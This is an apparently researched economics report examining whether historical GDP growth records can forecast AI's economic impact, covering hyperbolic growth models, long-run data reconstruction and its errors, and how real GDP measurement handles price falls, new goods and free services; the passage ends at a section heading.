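# Can historical economic growth trends forecast the economic impact of advanced AI?

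## What is being forecast: output, growth rates and explosive growth

Economic growth is the rise over time in the amount of goods and services an economy produces. Forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect growth often start from records of past growth. There are two such records, and extending one gives a very different forecast from extending the other.

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, with the Great Depression as the only large interruption. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), by the growth economist Charles Jones, starts from this steady growth. Electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet all spread during those years, but none of them seems to have changed the long-run rate, as Jones remarks in a passage that Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade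 or two at least* (2026) quotes.

The other record covers the whole world over ten thousand years, during which the growth rate itself rose. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) cites figures showing that world output first grew faster than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, faster than 0.3% around 1400 and faster than 3% shortly after 1900. An economy takes about 2,300 years to double at 0.03% annual growth and about 23 years at 3%.

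Extending the American line means holding the growth rate fixed, which makes output per person in 2100 a little over four times today's. Extending the world curve means assuming that the growth rate will keep rising as it has in the past. That rate took more than six thousand years to go from 0.03% to 0.3% and only about five hundred to go from 0.3% to 3%, so a naive extension puts the next tenfold rise, to 30%, within a few decades. The continuity view is that AI will keep growth near its past range, and the discontinuity view is that AI will lift growth far above it. People on both sides can appeal to history. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes constant exponential growth as "a recent historical anomaly". That is true over ten thousand years, but the richest countries have had roughly constant exponential growth for as long as anyone now making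 a forecast has been alive.

### Output and what produces it

Most of these forecasts concern gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a year. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for price changes, using a price index called a deflator. The adjustment can be large. For the second quarter of 2026, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) estimated that GDP grew at an annual rate of 8.0% in current dollars and 1.5% in real terms, with higher prices accounting for the difference. BEA also revises real figures after publication. Its *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) gives real growth of 2.2% for the same second quarter.

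Gross world product (GWP) is real GDP summed over all countries. The International Monetary Fund expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). Output per person is real GDP divided by population, so an economy that produces $20 trillion with 250 million people has an output per person of $80,000. If its output grows by 3% and its population by 1%, output per person grows by about 2%. A world growth rate near 3% is therefore consistent with an American rate of 2% per person. Davidson notes that many economists split GWP growth into the growth of output per person in the technologically leading countries, the catching-up of poorer countries, and population growth.

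To explain where output comes from, economists write it as a function of what goes into making it. The most common form of this production function is

Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

In a bakery, output (Y) is the loaves, capital (K) is the ovens and the building, and labour (L) is the hours the bakers work. Total factor productivity (TFP, or A) is the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not account for. If the bakers rearrange the kitchen and get more loaves from the same ovens in the same hours, A has gone up.

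The exponent a sets how much capital matters relative to labour. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give labour an exponent of 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for capital. For the United States, they assume a capital stock of $70 trillion and a labour force of 165 million, or about $424,000 of equipment and buildings per worker. With these exponents, doubling capital alone raises output by 23%, doubling labour alone raises it by 62%, and doubling both doubles it. A 10% rise in A raises output by 10% with no extra inputs. A second doubling of capital would raise output by another 23%, but it would take twice as much new capital as the first. Because of these diminishing returns, investment alone cannot sustain growth if A and L stay constant.

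The same equation, in growth rates, becomes a sum:

growth of Y ≈ growth of A + a × growth of K + (1−a) × growth of L

Statisticians can't observe A directly, so they calculate its growth by subtraction. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and labour by 1%. Capital accounts for 0.9 points of the growth and labour for 0.7, and the remaining 1.4 points are TFP growth. This residual includes the effects of new technology and better management, as well as any error in the other numbers.

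AI can enter this equation in more than one place, and much of the disagreement between forecasters comes from where they put it. A program that helps an accountant finish sooner looks like a modest rise in A. A program that does the accountant's whole job is closer to an addition to L. People can build this kind of labour in factories and data centres, so L grows with investment, as K does. Erdil and Besiroglu base their case for very fast growth on this possibility. Trammell and Korinek's central question is also whether capital will become a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own.

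### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes as long as the one before. Hyperbolic growth is growth whose percentage rate rises with the size of the thing growing. A single equation covers both:

dY/dt = g Y^c

The left side is the amount that output gains per year. Dividing both sides by Y gives the percentage growth rate, g Y^(c−1). If c equals 1, this rate is g whatever the size of the economy, and growth is exponential. If c is greater than 1, a bigger economy grows faster in percentage terms. In the table, both economies start at size 1 with a growth rate of 2% a year, and c is 2 for the hyperbolic one.

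| Size of economy | Exponential: year reached | Exponential: growth rate | Hyperbolic: year reached | Hyperbolic: years for the last doubling | Hyperbolic: growth rate at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% | 0 | – | 2% |
| 2 | 35 | 2% | 25 | 25 | 4% |
| 4 | 70 | 2% | 37.5 | 12.5 | 8% |
| 8 | 105 | 2% | 43.8 | 6.3 | 16% |
| 16 | 140 | 2% | 46.9 | 3.1 | 32% |
| Infinite | never | – | 50 | – | infinite |

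Each doubling on the hyperbolic path takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into fifty years. The date at which such a curve becomes infinite is called its singularity. No economy can produce an infinite amount of anything, so the equation must stop holding some time before that date. The date depends heavily on c. If c is 1.5 instead of 2, and growth still starts at 2%, the singularity moves from year 50 to year 100.

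A forecaster would struggle to tell the two economies apart at first. After ten years the exponential economy has reached 1.22 and the hyperbolic one 1.25, and the hyperbolic growth rate is still only 2.5%. Ordinary recessions and data revisions could easily hide a difference that small. A decade of unremarkable growth figures is therefore weak evidence of which curve an economy is on, at least early in the curve.

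Erdil and Besiroglu derive the hyperbolic form from increasing returns. If an economy uses its output to increase every input, and doubling all the inputs more than doubles output, c is above 1. Some authors prefer the wider term "super-exponential", which covers any path with a rising growth rate, whether or not it ends in a singularity.

### What growth rates add up to

Small differences between growth rates compound into large differences in how rich people become. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, advise forecasters to first decide how much richer people will be in 15 years, then work out the growth rate this implies. Becoming twice as rich in 15 years takes growth of only 4.7% a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6% a year, and another 15 years at that rate would make people a hundred times as rich as they were at the start.

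| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 10 years | Size after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 4% | 18 | 1.5 times | 3.2 times |
| 15% | 5 | 4 times | 66 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 14 times | 2,620 times |

An economy whose annual growth rises from 2% to 4% is about a fifth larger after a decade than it would have been, and nearly 80% larger after three. That would be a historic break from the American record, but it counts as a cautious forecast in the debate about AI. In the 30% row, a single year of growth adds as much, proportionally, as 13 years at 2%, and three decades would multiply output more than two thousand times. Even a steady, slower growth rate can bring large changes in daily life if it lasts long enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* cites the historian Ian Morris's observation that a century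 at 3.5% would make the world economy about 30 times bigger, which Morris thinks impossible without profound changes in how people produce things.

### When growth counts as explosive

Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of gross world product (GWP) above 30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. Erdil and Besiroglu require real GWP in a given year to exceed 130% of its maximum in all previous years, so that recovering lost output does not count. If a catastrophe cut world output from 100 to 60 and output rose to 90 the next year, it would have grown by 50% but would still be below its earlier peak. Their definition refers to output as competent statistical agencies would measure it, including new products.

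This report uses "explosive growth" in this sense from here on, and the definition applies to the whole world. Several East Asian economies achieved double-digit growth while catching up with richer countries, and Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a published debate on the subject, cites them as a precedent. But those economies could adopt existing technology, while the world as a whole has no richer economy to copy. The definition also sets no minimum duration, so a surge in output from rapid automation, one of the three mechanisms that Erdil and Besiroglu propose, would qualify even if it proved temporary.

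The threshold is a convention, and others exist. The debate in *Asterisk* uses growth of about 20%. In GATE, a simulation model from the research group Epoch AI, growth may pass 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of economically useful tasks. Passing 30% a year takes automation of close to 50 to 70% of tasks, according to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*. A forecaster who accepts the model could therefore give different answers to "will growth be explosive?" depending on the threshold.

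Other economists use "explosive" to describe the shape of the curve. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), growth becomes explosive when feedback from technology and from higher output outweighs the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, and the economy then follows a path to a singularity. An economy can meet one definition without meeting the other. A world economy that grew at a constant 35% a year would pass the threshold even though its growth was only exponential, while one on a hyperbolic curve whose growth rate had so far risen only from 0.03% to 0.3% would be far below the threshold.

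### Level, peak and date

The lowest published forecast of AI's effect on growth listed in Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) is the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 percentage points of extra total factor productivity (TFP) growth a year. At the top of the range of published forecasts, GATE projects growth of about 30% a year by 2035 on its default settings, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks that 30% or more is possible by the end of this decade, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026).

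These forecasts differ partly because people disagree about AI and partly because the forecasts measure different things: the size of the economy at some date, its peak growth rate, and when growth will speed up. Suppose two economies start at the same size and both double in 15 years. One grows at 4.7% throughout, while the other grows at 2% for ten years and then at 10.4% for five. They are the same size in year 15, but their peak growth rates differ and only the second accelerates. An observer of the second economy in year nine would correctly report that growth had not yet sped up.

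In the three scenarios of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), US GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would have been without AI. In the most extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. "A third larger" and "15% a year" thus describe the same scenario, but growth reaches 15% only at the end of the period, since almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. Mistaking a final rate for an average can cause large errors over longer spans. *The economic alignment problem* includes a scenario in which world growth rises linearly from about 2% in 2026 to 18% in 2045, leaving output in 2045 at roughly seven times its starting level. With 18% growth from the outset, it would be 27 times that level.

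A rise in the level of output can also be mistaken for a lasting rise in its growth rate. If AI makes the economy 7% larger over ten years and then has no further effect, it adds 0.68 points a year to growth for that decade. Growth then returns to its earlier rate, and the economy stays 7% larger. Differences in units can also cause confusion. Cunningham's list includes an OECD estimate for the United States of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year of extra TFP growth, which is 0.4 to 0.9 points in the same study when measured as growth in labour productivity, or output per worker. The labour productivity figure is higher partly because firms install more capital when A rises, which adds further output. In the production function above, with a at 0.3, a gain in A eventually raises output by about 1.4 times the gain.

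Forecasts cover different periods, and this causes the most needless disagreement between them. Davidson asks whether explosive growth could occur at any time before 2100 and finds it plausible but far from certain. Moll and Imas call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years, and say explicitly that they are not arguing about 2080 or 2100. A burst of 30% growth in the 2070s would be consistent with both views.

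## How the long-run output series are put together

Governments began to measure the output of whole economies only in the 1930s and 1940s. Every figure for an earlier date is a reconstruction, and the evidence gets thinner the further back a series goes. Estimates of American output since 1870 are therefore more reliable than estimates of world output since 10,000 BCE.

### National accounts and the Maddison Project

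Official GDP figures go back to 1929 for the United States and 1948 for Britain. Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up incomes, spending on finished goods and services, or the value that each industry adds to the materials it buys. Bolt and van Zanden, two economic historians, rate the figures for every region from 1950 onwards as high quality, although they call those for sub-Saharan Africa comparatively weak.

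For earlier dates, historians estimate GDP from production censuses, tax records, trade figures, wages and prices. The economist Angus Maddison combined many such estimates into a single database covering most of the world. Since his death in 2010, researchers at the University of Groningen, including Bolt and van Zanden, have continued the work as the Maddison Project. Its 2023 release includes income estimates from centuries before the Industrial Revolution for 13 countries, according to the Groningen research centre's announcement, *The Maddison Project* (GGDC, 2024).

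To compare countries, Maddison first estimated how rich each one was in 1990 at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in what a dollar buys in each country. He then worked backwards using each country's own growth rates. Suppose a country produced $10,000 per person in 1990, and historians think this figure had grown by 2% a year for a century. Output per person in 1890 would have been $1,380. If the true growth rate was 1.8%, it would have been $1,680, over a fifth more.

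The choice of benchmark year also matters. When Bolt and van Zanden worked backwards from 2011 prices, Iraq came out as the richest country in 1820, perhaps because oil was so expensive in 2011. They kept 1990 as the main benchmark because it agreed better with independent comparisons of incomes before 1940 and put fewer countries' incomes below subsistence. Even so, they rate no region's 1820 figures better than third on their four-grade quality scale, the grade for estimates from indirect data.

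The longest series with regular updates, Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run*, combines three sources. It uses World Bank figures from 1990 onwards and extends them back to 1820 with the Maddison Project's growth rates, then to the year 1 with growth rates from the last database Maddison himself produced.

### Output in ancient and prehistoric times

An ancient GWP figure is an estimate of population multiplied by an estimate of income per person. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) multiplies 4 million people by $400 a year to get a GWP of $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE. The $400 is Maddison's estimate of subsistence income in 1990 dollars. A review of his work, Connections' *Contours of the World Economy 1-2030 AD*, notes that he gave the same $400 to any society he considered primitive enough. If income hardly moves from this floor, GWP can grow only through population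 growth.

The best-known series for prehistory comes from the economist Bradford De Long's *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998). De Long took his populations from the economist Michael Kremer and estimated income per person from population growth. Between 1820 and the Second World War, world population grew faster when people were richer, and each extra percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more output per person. De Long assumed that the same relationship held in earlier times. His preferred series multiplies population by income per person, so both numbers are based on population estimates.

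De Long also adjusted for new goods. Because about three-quarters of today's spending goes on things that did not exist in 1800, he multiplied the growth in output per person since then by an additional factor of four, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. He published one alternative series without this adjustment and another with constant income before 1500.

| Year | Population (millions) | GWP, preferred series (billions of 1990 dollars) | GWP, no new-goods adjustment | GWP, constant income before 1500 |
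|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 0.37 | 1.38 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 170 | 18.5 | 68.7 | 19.5 |
| 1500 | 425 | 58.7 | 218 | 48.7 |
| 1800 | 900 | 175 | 650 | 189 |
| 2000 | 6,272 | 41,017 | 38,282 | 41,017 |

In the series without the new-goods adjustment, GWP rises 158-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1500, while population rises 106-fold and income per person only 1.5-fold. A curve fitted to early GWP is therefore mostly fitted to guesses about population. The new-goods adjustment matters more after 1800, raising average GWP growth over the next two centuries from 2.1% to 2.8% a year.

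### World output since 1500

In the next table, the totals for 1900 to 1990 are Bolt and van Zanden's world averages for output per person multiplied by De Long's population figures. Our World in Data's *Gross domestic product (GDP)* uses the same method. The totals for 1500 and 1820 come from the website Human Progress, whose figure for 1900 is about 5% lower than the table's. The 2023 total is the 1990 total multiplied by 2.78, the growth factor since 1990 that Statistics Times reports at purchasing power parity.

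| Year | GWP (trillions of 2011 dollars) | Annual GWP growth since the previous date | Annual growth per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 0.43 | – | – |
| 1820 | 1.2 | 0.3% | – |
| 1900 | 3.6 | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| 1920 | 4.1 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 1940 | 6.9 | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| 1950 | 8.4 | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 1960 | 13.2 | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| 1970 | 22.0 | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 1980 | 32.2 | 3.9% | 2.0% |
| 1990 | 43.5 | 3.1% | 1.3% |
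| 2023 | 121 | 3.1% | about 2% |

World economic growth was fastest in the 1960s and peaked at 6.56% in 1964, according to Statistics Times' *Gross World Product*. That peak is less than a quarter of the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

The interwar slump hardly shows in the table because the average for 1920 to 1940 mixes the Depression with the years on either side of it. The economist Rafael Guthmann uses dates that separate them better in *On the measurement of growth over the long run* (2025). In that paper's figures, world output per person grew by 1.0% a year from 1913 to 1929, 0.3% from 1929 to 1938, and 2.5% from 1950 to 1970.

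It is less clear how much growth has slowed since the peak. Our World in Data (2025) describes world output per person as rising steadily by roughly 2% a year in recent decades, interrupted only in 2008–09 and 2020. Bolt and van Zanden estimate that it grew by 2.9% a year between 2000 and 2010, almost as fast as in the 1960s. Their figure depends partly on how they adjusted growth rates between 1990 and 2011 to fit the price comparisons for those two years.

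Guthmann's main criticism is that long-run series join historians' estimates to official figures, which tend to show higher growth because modern statistical offices use different methods. For the United States between 1929 and 1957, official accounts give growth of 3.61% a year, while the economist John Kendrick's historical estimate was 2.95%. A series that switches from historians' estimates to official figures will therefore show some acceleration even if the economy didn't speed up. In the Maddison Project's 2020 release, growth in world output per person more than doubles, from 1.01% a year in 1870–1950 to 2.22% in 1950–2019. When Guthmann makes the two periods comparable, the acceleration is considerably smaller, from 1.07% to 1.80%.

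### Errors in the early figures

The errors are much larger before 1500. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane 2021) examines the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, from which economists usually take early population figures. Maddison used the *Atlas* extensively for the years before 1500 and changed only 23% of its figures for the year 1000.

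McEvedy and Jones gave populations for Germany, Poland and the Maghreb in periods for which, by their own account, they had almost no evidence. They gave Afghanistan half of Iran's population in every year before 1900. In 35% of the countries they covered, the population exactly doubles between the year 1 and the year 1000. Their rounding adds further error. Their figures show Portugal's population growing by 39% between 1400 and 1500, but even if the underlying estimates are right, the rounding means the true increase could be anything from 19% to 58%.

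Guinnane mainly criticises studies that compare countries, and a mistake about any one country matters less in a world total. If the errors were independent, many would cancel out. But McEvedy and Jones often assumed that neighbouring countries grew at the same rate, so one wrong guess can affect the estimates for a whole region.

Circularity is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to extend the curve. McEvedy and Jones defended their low world total for the year 1 partly by arguing that it fitted the exponential curve they expected population to follow. A forecaster who fits a curve to their figures may therefore be recovering an assumption they made in 1978. The similarity of other population series offers little reassurance. De Long noted that agreement does not make the estimates correct, and Guinnane adds that McEvedy and Jones's figures match earlier ones largely because they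 were constructed to do so.

Research on individual countries has improved some of these numbers. McEvedy and Jones estimated that the population of England and Wales grew by 0.26% a year between 1650 and 1700, but a later reconstruction from records of births and deaths found that it shrank slightly. Felice reports in *The Challenges of Updating the Contours of the World Economy* that new work puts European output per person in 1500 above $1,000, against Maddison's $771. If so, Europe grew faster before 1500 and more slowly over the next three centuries than Maddison thought. Two teams working independently found that China's output per person fell by about a third in the eighteenth century, which suggests that careful reconstruction can produce more than guesses.

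Book and Sword's *Economists vs Historians on Economic History* argues that people in the ancient world exchanged only a tiny fraction of goods and services for money, so GDP is a poor description of what they produced. This objection applies to the whole exercise, so better population figures would not resolve it.

### What survives the errors

Ancient growth was much slower than modern growth, even if the estimates of ancient output are very wrong. In De Long's series without the new-goods adjustment, GWP grew by about 0.12% a year between the year 1 and 1800. If GWP in the year 1 was actually four times higher than estimated, growth was 0.05% a year, and if it was four times lower, growth was 0.20%. All three rates are far below the 3% of recent decades. If growth had averaged even 1% a year over those eighteen centuries, the entire world would have produced about $11,000 in the year 1,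 enough to keep 27 people at subsistence.

The shape of the early curve is much less reliable. The hyperbolic growth rate g Y^(c−1) is a straight line with slope c − 1 when plotted against output on logarithmic scales, so a forecaster can estimate c by comparing each period's growth rate with the size of the economy at the start of that period.

De Long estimates the world's population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 5 million in 5000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1, 265 million in 1000, 425 million in 1500 and 900 million in 1800. Multiplying these figures by $400 per person per year gives an output series whose best-fitting line has a c of 1.47. The time left until the singularity is 1 divided by the product of (c − 1) and the current growth rate, so an economy growing at 3% would reach it in 71 years.

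De Long mentions that Blaxter put the population in 5000 BCE at 40 million, about eight times the usual estimate of 5 million. With the usual figure, growth speeds up after 5000 BCE, from 0.004% a year to 0.07%. Changing only this number to Blaxter's makes growth slow down instead, from 0.05% to 0.03%. The table shows how the fitted trend changes with Blaxter's figure and with a later starting date.

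| Data used in the fit | c | Years to the singularity from 3% growth |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, De Long's populations | 1.47 | 71 |
| The same, with Blaxter's figure for 5000 BCE | 1.28 | 118 |
| From 5000 BCE, De Long's populations | 1.15 | 218 |
| From the year 1, De Long's populations | 2.89 | 18 |

These are crude fits to at most five periods, and adding the better data after 1800 would narrow the range. But changing only the start date moves the singularity by up to two centuries. In *Historical economic growth trends*, the research group AI Impacts found a similar sensitivity using more of De Long's data. The trend from about 0 to 500 CE leads to a singularity between 1700 and 2000, the trend from 500 to 1000 to one around 2100, and the trend from 1300 to 1950 to one in the late twentieth century. The historical record supports the claim that growth has sped up enormously since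 ancient times, but it can't provide a reliable date for a singularity.

### Whose growth to extend

A forecaster also has to choose between output data for the whole world and data for only the countries at the technological frontier. Catch-up by poorer countries can raise world growth without any advance at the frontier. Suppose rich and poor countries each produce half of world output and both grow by 2% a year. If growth in the poor countries rises to 6% while the rich countries stay at 2%, world growth doubles to 4%.

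Between 1950 and 1970, output per person grew by 8.4% a year in Japan and 2.3% in the United States, according to Bolt and van Zanden's figures. They attribute the postwar peak in world growth mainly to this kind of catch-up. The gap between world and frontier growth was wide again from 2000 to 2016, when output per person rose by 2.5% a year worldwide, 0.9% in the United States and 6.3% in China. A forecaster who used the world figure to measure technological progress would have overestimated progress at the frontier. Catch-up growth also dwindles as poorer countries approach the frontier, so extrapolating from a period of rapid catch-up assumes that a large gap will always remain.

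Whether the long acceleration in world growth has stopped depends partly on how countries are weighted. The usual world average weights each country's growth by its share of output. Bolt and van Zanden also weight countries by population, which comes closer to the growth that a typical person experiences. Weighted by output, growth in output per person peaked at 3.1% a year in the 1960s. When weighted by population, it was fastest in 2000–2010, at 4.2%, because so many people live in countries that were catching up.

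The choice between total output and output per person matters most for the past sixty years. In the 1960s, population growth accounted for about two of the 5.2 percentage points of annual GWP growth. Roodman notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and has since halved, which explains some of the slowdown in GWP. A forecaster who extends total output therefore has to make an assumption about population too.

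The start date of a frontier series also affects its growth rate and which countries it includes. Bolt and van Zanden's figures imply that American output per person grew by 1.2% a year from 1820 to 1870 and by 1.7% from 1870 to 2016, somewhat below the usual 2%. Britain took the lead from the Netherlands around 1780, and the United States overtook Britain around 1880. A frontier series that starts in 1700 therefore has to switch countries twice, while an American series that starts in 1870 follows a country that forecasters now know became the leader.

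## What real GDP measures and what it misses

The 2% American trend is in real GDP per person, which nobody observes directly. Statisticians see how many dollars people spend and have to work out how much of each year's change came from prices. This is easy for a product that stays the same, but much harder when products improve or when people get something free that they used to buy. AI could make both more common.

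### From spending to real output

*Estimating Methods* (2023) describes how the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) calculates official real GDP. For most categories of spending, the agency divides the dollar total by a price index. If people spend $14 on a category whose prices have risen by 12% since the reference year, real spending is $14 / 1.12, or $12.50.

Combining the categories takes another step, because their prices change at different rates. In BEA's example, people buy 10 apples at 20 cents and 30 oranges at 10 cents in the first year. In the second year they buy 20 apples at 25 cents and 20 oranges at 20 cents. Spending rises from $5 to $9. At first-year prices, real output has grown by 20%, but at second-year prices it has grown by only 5.9%, because oranges have doubled in price and people are buying fewer of them. BEA takes the geometric mean of the two, known as a Fisher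 index:

real growth factor = √(1.20 × 1.059) = 1.127, or growth of 12.7%

BEA repeats this for each pair of consecutive years and multiplies the results together, a method called chain weighting. Before 1996, it valued every year's output at a single reference year's prices. That tended to overstate growth after the reference year, because people buy more of products that get cheaper, and the old, higher prices gave those products too much weight.

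### When one product becomes very cheap

Chain weighting matters a great deal for AI. In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers each earn $1 and either write software or cut hair. At first, a worker can produce one unit of either, and 20 workers write software. Software output per worker then quadruples every decade, while haircuts per worker stay constant.

How spending responds to a fall in price depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. The table uses 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues assume for tasks in their growth model. At 0.5, a 75% fall in the price of software doubles the amount of software people buy per haircut, so spending on software halves relative to spending on haircuts.

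| Decade | Price of software | Software | Haircuts | Software's share of spending | Growth over the decade, chain-weighted | Growth over the decade, at starting prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $1.00 | 20 | 80 | 20% | – | – |
| 1 | $0.25 | 44 | 89 | 11% | 25% | 33% |
| 2 | $0.063 | 94 | 94 | 5.9% | 13% | 41% |
| 3 | $0.016 | 194 | 97 | 3.0% | 7% | 55% |
| 4 | $0.004 | 394 | 98 | 1.5% | 3% | 69% |

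Software improves as fast in the fourth decade as in the first, but chain-weighted growth falls from 25% to 3%. With the old fixed weights, the same economy appears to accelerate. The chain-weighted figures are the better guide to what people gain. By the fourth decade, people spend only 1.5% of their income on software, and additional software is worth little to them compared with another haircut. Better statistics would therefore not remove the slowdown. If the elasticity were above 1, people would spend a growing share of their income on software and growth would speed up. A later section examines how far such weak links hold back actual economies.

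*How Government Statistics Adjust for Potential Biases from Quality Change* (Groshen, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) estimates that errors in computer prices took 0.08 percentage points off American GDP growth in 2000 but only 0.03 points in 2015. The errors themselves had grown, but investment in computers and related equipment had fallen from 1.0% of GDP to 0.4%. Erica Groshen had just stepped down as head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles most of the price indexes, and Brian Moyer was running the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA).

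### Better products and new ones

To measure inflation, BLS staff try to find the price of exactly the same item each month. For consumer prices, they succeeded 73% of the time between December 2013 and November 2014. Another 22% of items were temporarily unavailable, such as swimwear in winter, and 5% had permanently disappeared. Some replacements differed enough from the old items to need a quality adjustment.

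The Bureau of Labor Statistics has several ways to adjust prices for changes in quality. It can ask the manufacturer what a new feature is worth, or use a statistical model to estimate how much buyers pay for each characteristic, such as a computer's memory. If neither is possible, it can compare the prices of the old and new products while both are on sale and attribute the whole difference to quality. With this last method, a new product that does the same job for a tenth of the price counts as one-tenth as good, and the price index shows no fall.

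Entirely new kinds of product used to enter the consumer price index late. Bresnahan and Gordon (1996) note in *Introduction to "The Economics of New Goods"* that the Bureau of Labor Statistics added cars in 1935 and video recorders in 1987, about a decade after video recorders began selling in volume. Prices often fall fastest in a product's early years. Adjusted for quality and general inflation, car prices fell by about 5% a year between 1906 and 1940.

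The economist William Nordhaus avoided the problem of comparing old and new products by pricing the service they provide. In the study that opens Bresnahan and Gordon's volume, he collected data on the light output and energy use of devices from the open fire to the compact fluorescent lamp, and calculated the price of a given amount of light. The lamp gives about 30,000 times as much light per unit of energy as the fire. In current dollars, light in 1992 cost one three-hundredth of what it did in 1800.

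A conventional price index would have followed the price of the fuel instead. Nordhaus found that the price of light fell by 3.6% a year relative to such an index, which compounds to a roughly thousandfold gap over 192 years. BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* cites Nordhaus's finding that, at the start of that period, 60 hours of work a year, spent making candles or earning the money to buy them, kept a single candle burning for two hours and twenty minutes each evening.

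Nordhaus then extended the argument from light to the whole economy, which took much more guesswork. He sorted goods and services into three groups according to how much technology had changed them, and assumed a rate of error for each group. The table shows how these assumed errors affect estimates of real wages between 1800 and 1992. The last row is a check by the economist Charles Hulten, who worked backwards from American disposable income per person in 1991.

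| | Official data | Nordhaus, low error | Nordhaus, high error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in real wages | 13 times | 40 times | 190 times |
| Growth per year | 1.3% | 1.9% | 2.8% |
| Implied income per person in 1800, in 1991 dollars | $1,300 | $430 | $90 |

The high estimate cannot be right, because it is less than a quarter of Maddison's $400 figure for subsistence income. Even the low estimate leaves almost nothing above subsistence. Bresnahan and Gordon suggest that such calculations go wrong because they value old and new goods by modern tastes and ignore diminishing returns. The thousandth lamp in a house is worth much less than the first.

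Bresnahan and Gordon also describe a thought experiment about mail-order catalogues. Official price indexes imply that an American in 1993 needed more than ten times as many dollars as one in 1893 to live equally well. Because the 1993 catalogue offered goods that nobody could buy in 1893, Bresnahan and Gordon guess that most people would say three, five or seven times as many. If so, the official indexes overstated inflation by roughly 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year. Nordhaus's low estimate implies an error of 0.6 points a year, and De Long's fourfold adjustment for new goods since 1800 implies about 0.7.

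Estimates for recent decades are similar. Groshen and colleagues combined earlier studies of individual products and concluded that errors in accounting for quality changes and new goods reduced measured GDP growth by about 0.4 percentage points a year between 2000 and 2015. Broda and Weinstein (2010), in *Product Creation and Destruction*, studied a large sector of the American economy and found that accounting for products that enter and leave the market lowers measured inflation there by 0.8 percentage points a year.

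### Free services and GDP-B

GDP counts what people pay, which can be far less than what a product is worth to them. Economists call the difference between the most a buyer would pay and the actual price consumer surplus. *How much is social media worth?* reports an estimate that eBay's users gained a median surplus of $4 per transaction in 2003, and $7 billion in total. When a service is free, its whole value to the user is surplus.

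Surplus is hard to observe, so some economists have estimated it by offering people money to give up a service. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-Being*, found that the median user wanted about $48 to give up Facebook for a month. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, used the same kind of experiment to build a broader measure of growth. They offered 2,885 American Facebook users between $1 and $1,000 to give up the service for a month. To make the choice real, they told participants that they would enforce one in every 200 decisions and check whether the person logged in.

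The median price was $42.17 a month, or $506 a year. Across 202 million American users, this comes to $102 billion in 2017, about half a percent of GDP. Adding it to national income raises average annual growth between 2003 and 2017 by 0.05 percentage points.

GDP-B, the broader measure, also tries to count what users gained when Facebook first appeared. This requires a reservation price, the price in 2003 at which nobody would have wanted the 2017 version of Facebook. The result is sensitive to this price. Official growth averaged 1.83% a year over the period. Including Facebook raises it to 1.91% with the central estimate of $2,152 a year, 1.84% with $780 and 2.20% with $8,126. The $8,126 estimate comes from the same data with the two most extreme payments left in.

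Better smartphone cameras have a larger estimated effect, about 0.63 points a year, but the evidence comes from a laboratory at a Dutch university and is a weaker guide to the American population. Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain why official figures can even move in the wrong direction. Suppose a consumer who used to buy a $200 camera and a $300 phone can now buy a $300 phone with an equally good camera inside. The consumer loses nothing and spends $200 less, but the contribution to GDP also falls by $200 unless statisticians adjust for the better phone.

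Groshen and colleagues reply to such criticism that GDP was meant to measure market production, not welfare. It has always left out unpaid cooking, housework and the benefit people get from things beyond what they pay for them. Advertising pays for many free services, and its cost is already included in the prices of what advertisers sell. American advertising spending has been about 1.3% of GDP for decades, so counting free content as consumption would change little.

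Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that GDP measures production, and say this is why a second measure is necessary. Advertisers pay for attention, so their spending doesn't measure how much users value what they see, and services such as Wikipedia carry no advertising. A forecaster can accept both positions, since GDP is reasonable to predict even though it doesn't measure how much better off people will be.

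### The productivity J-curve

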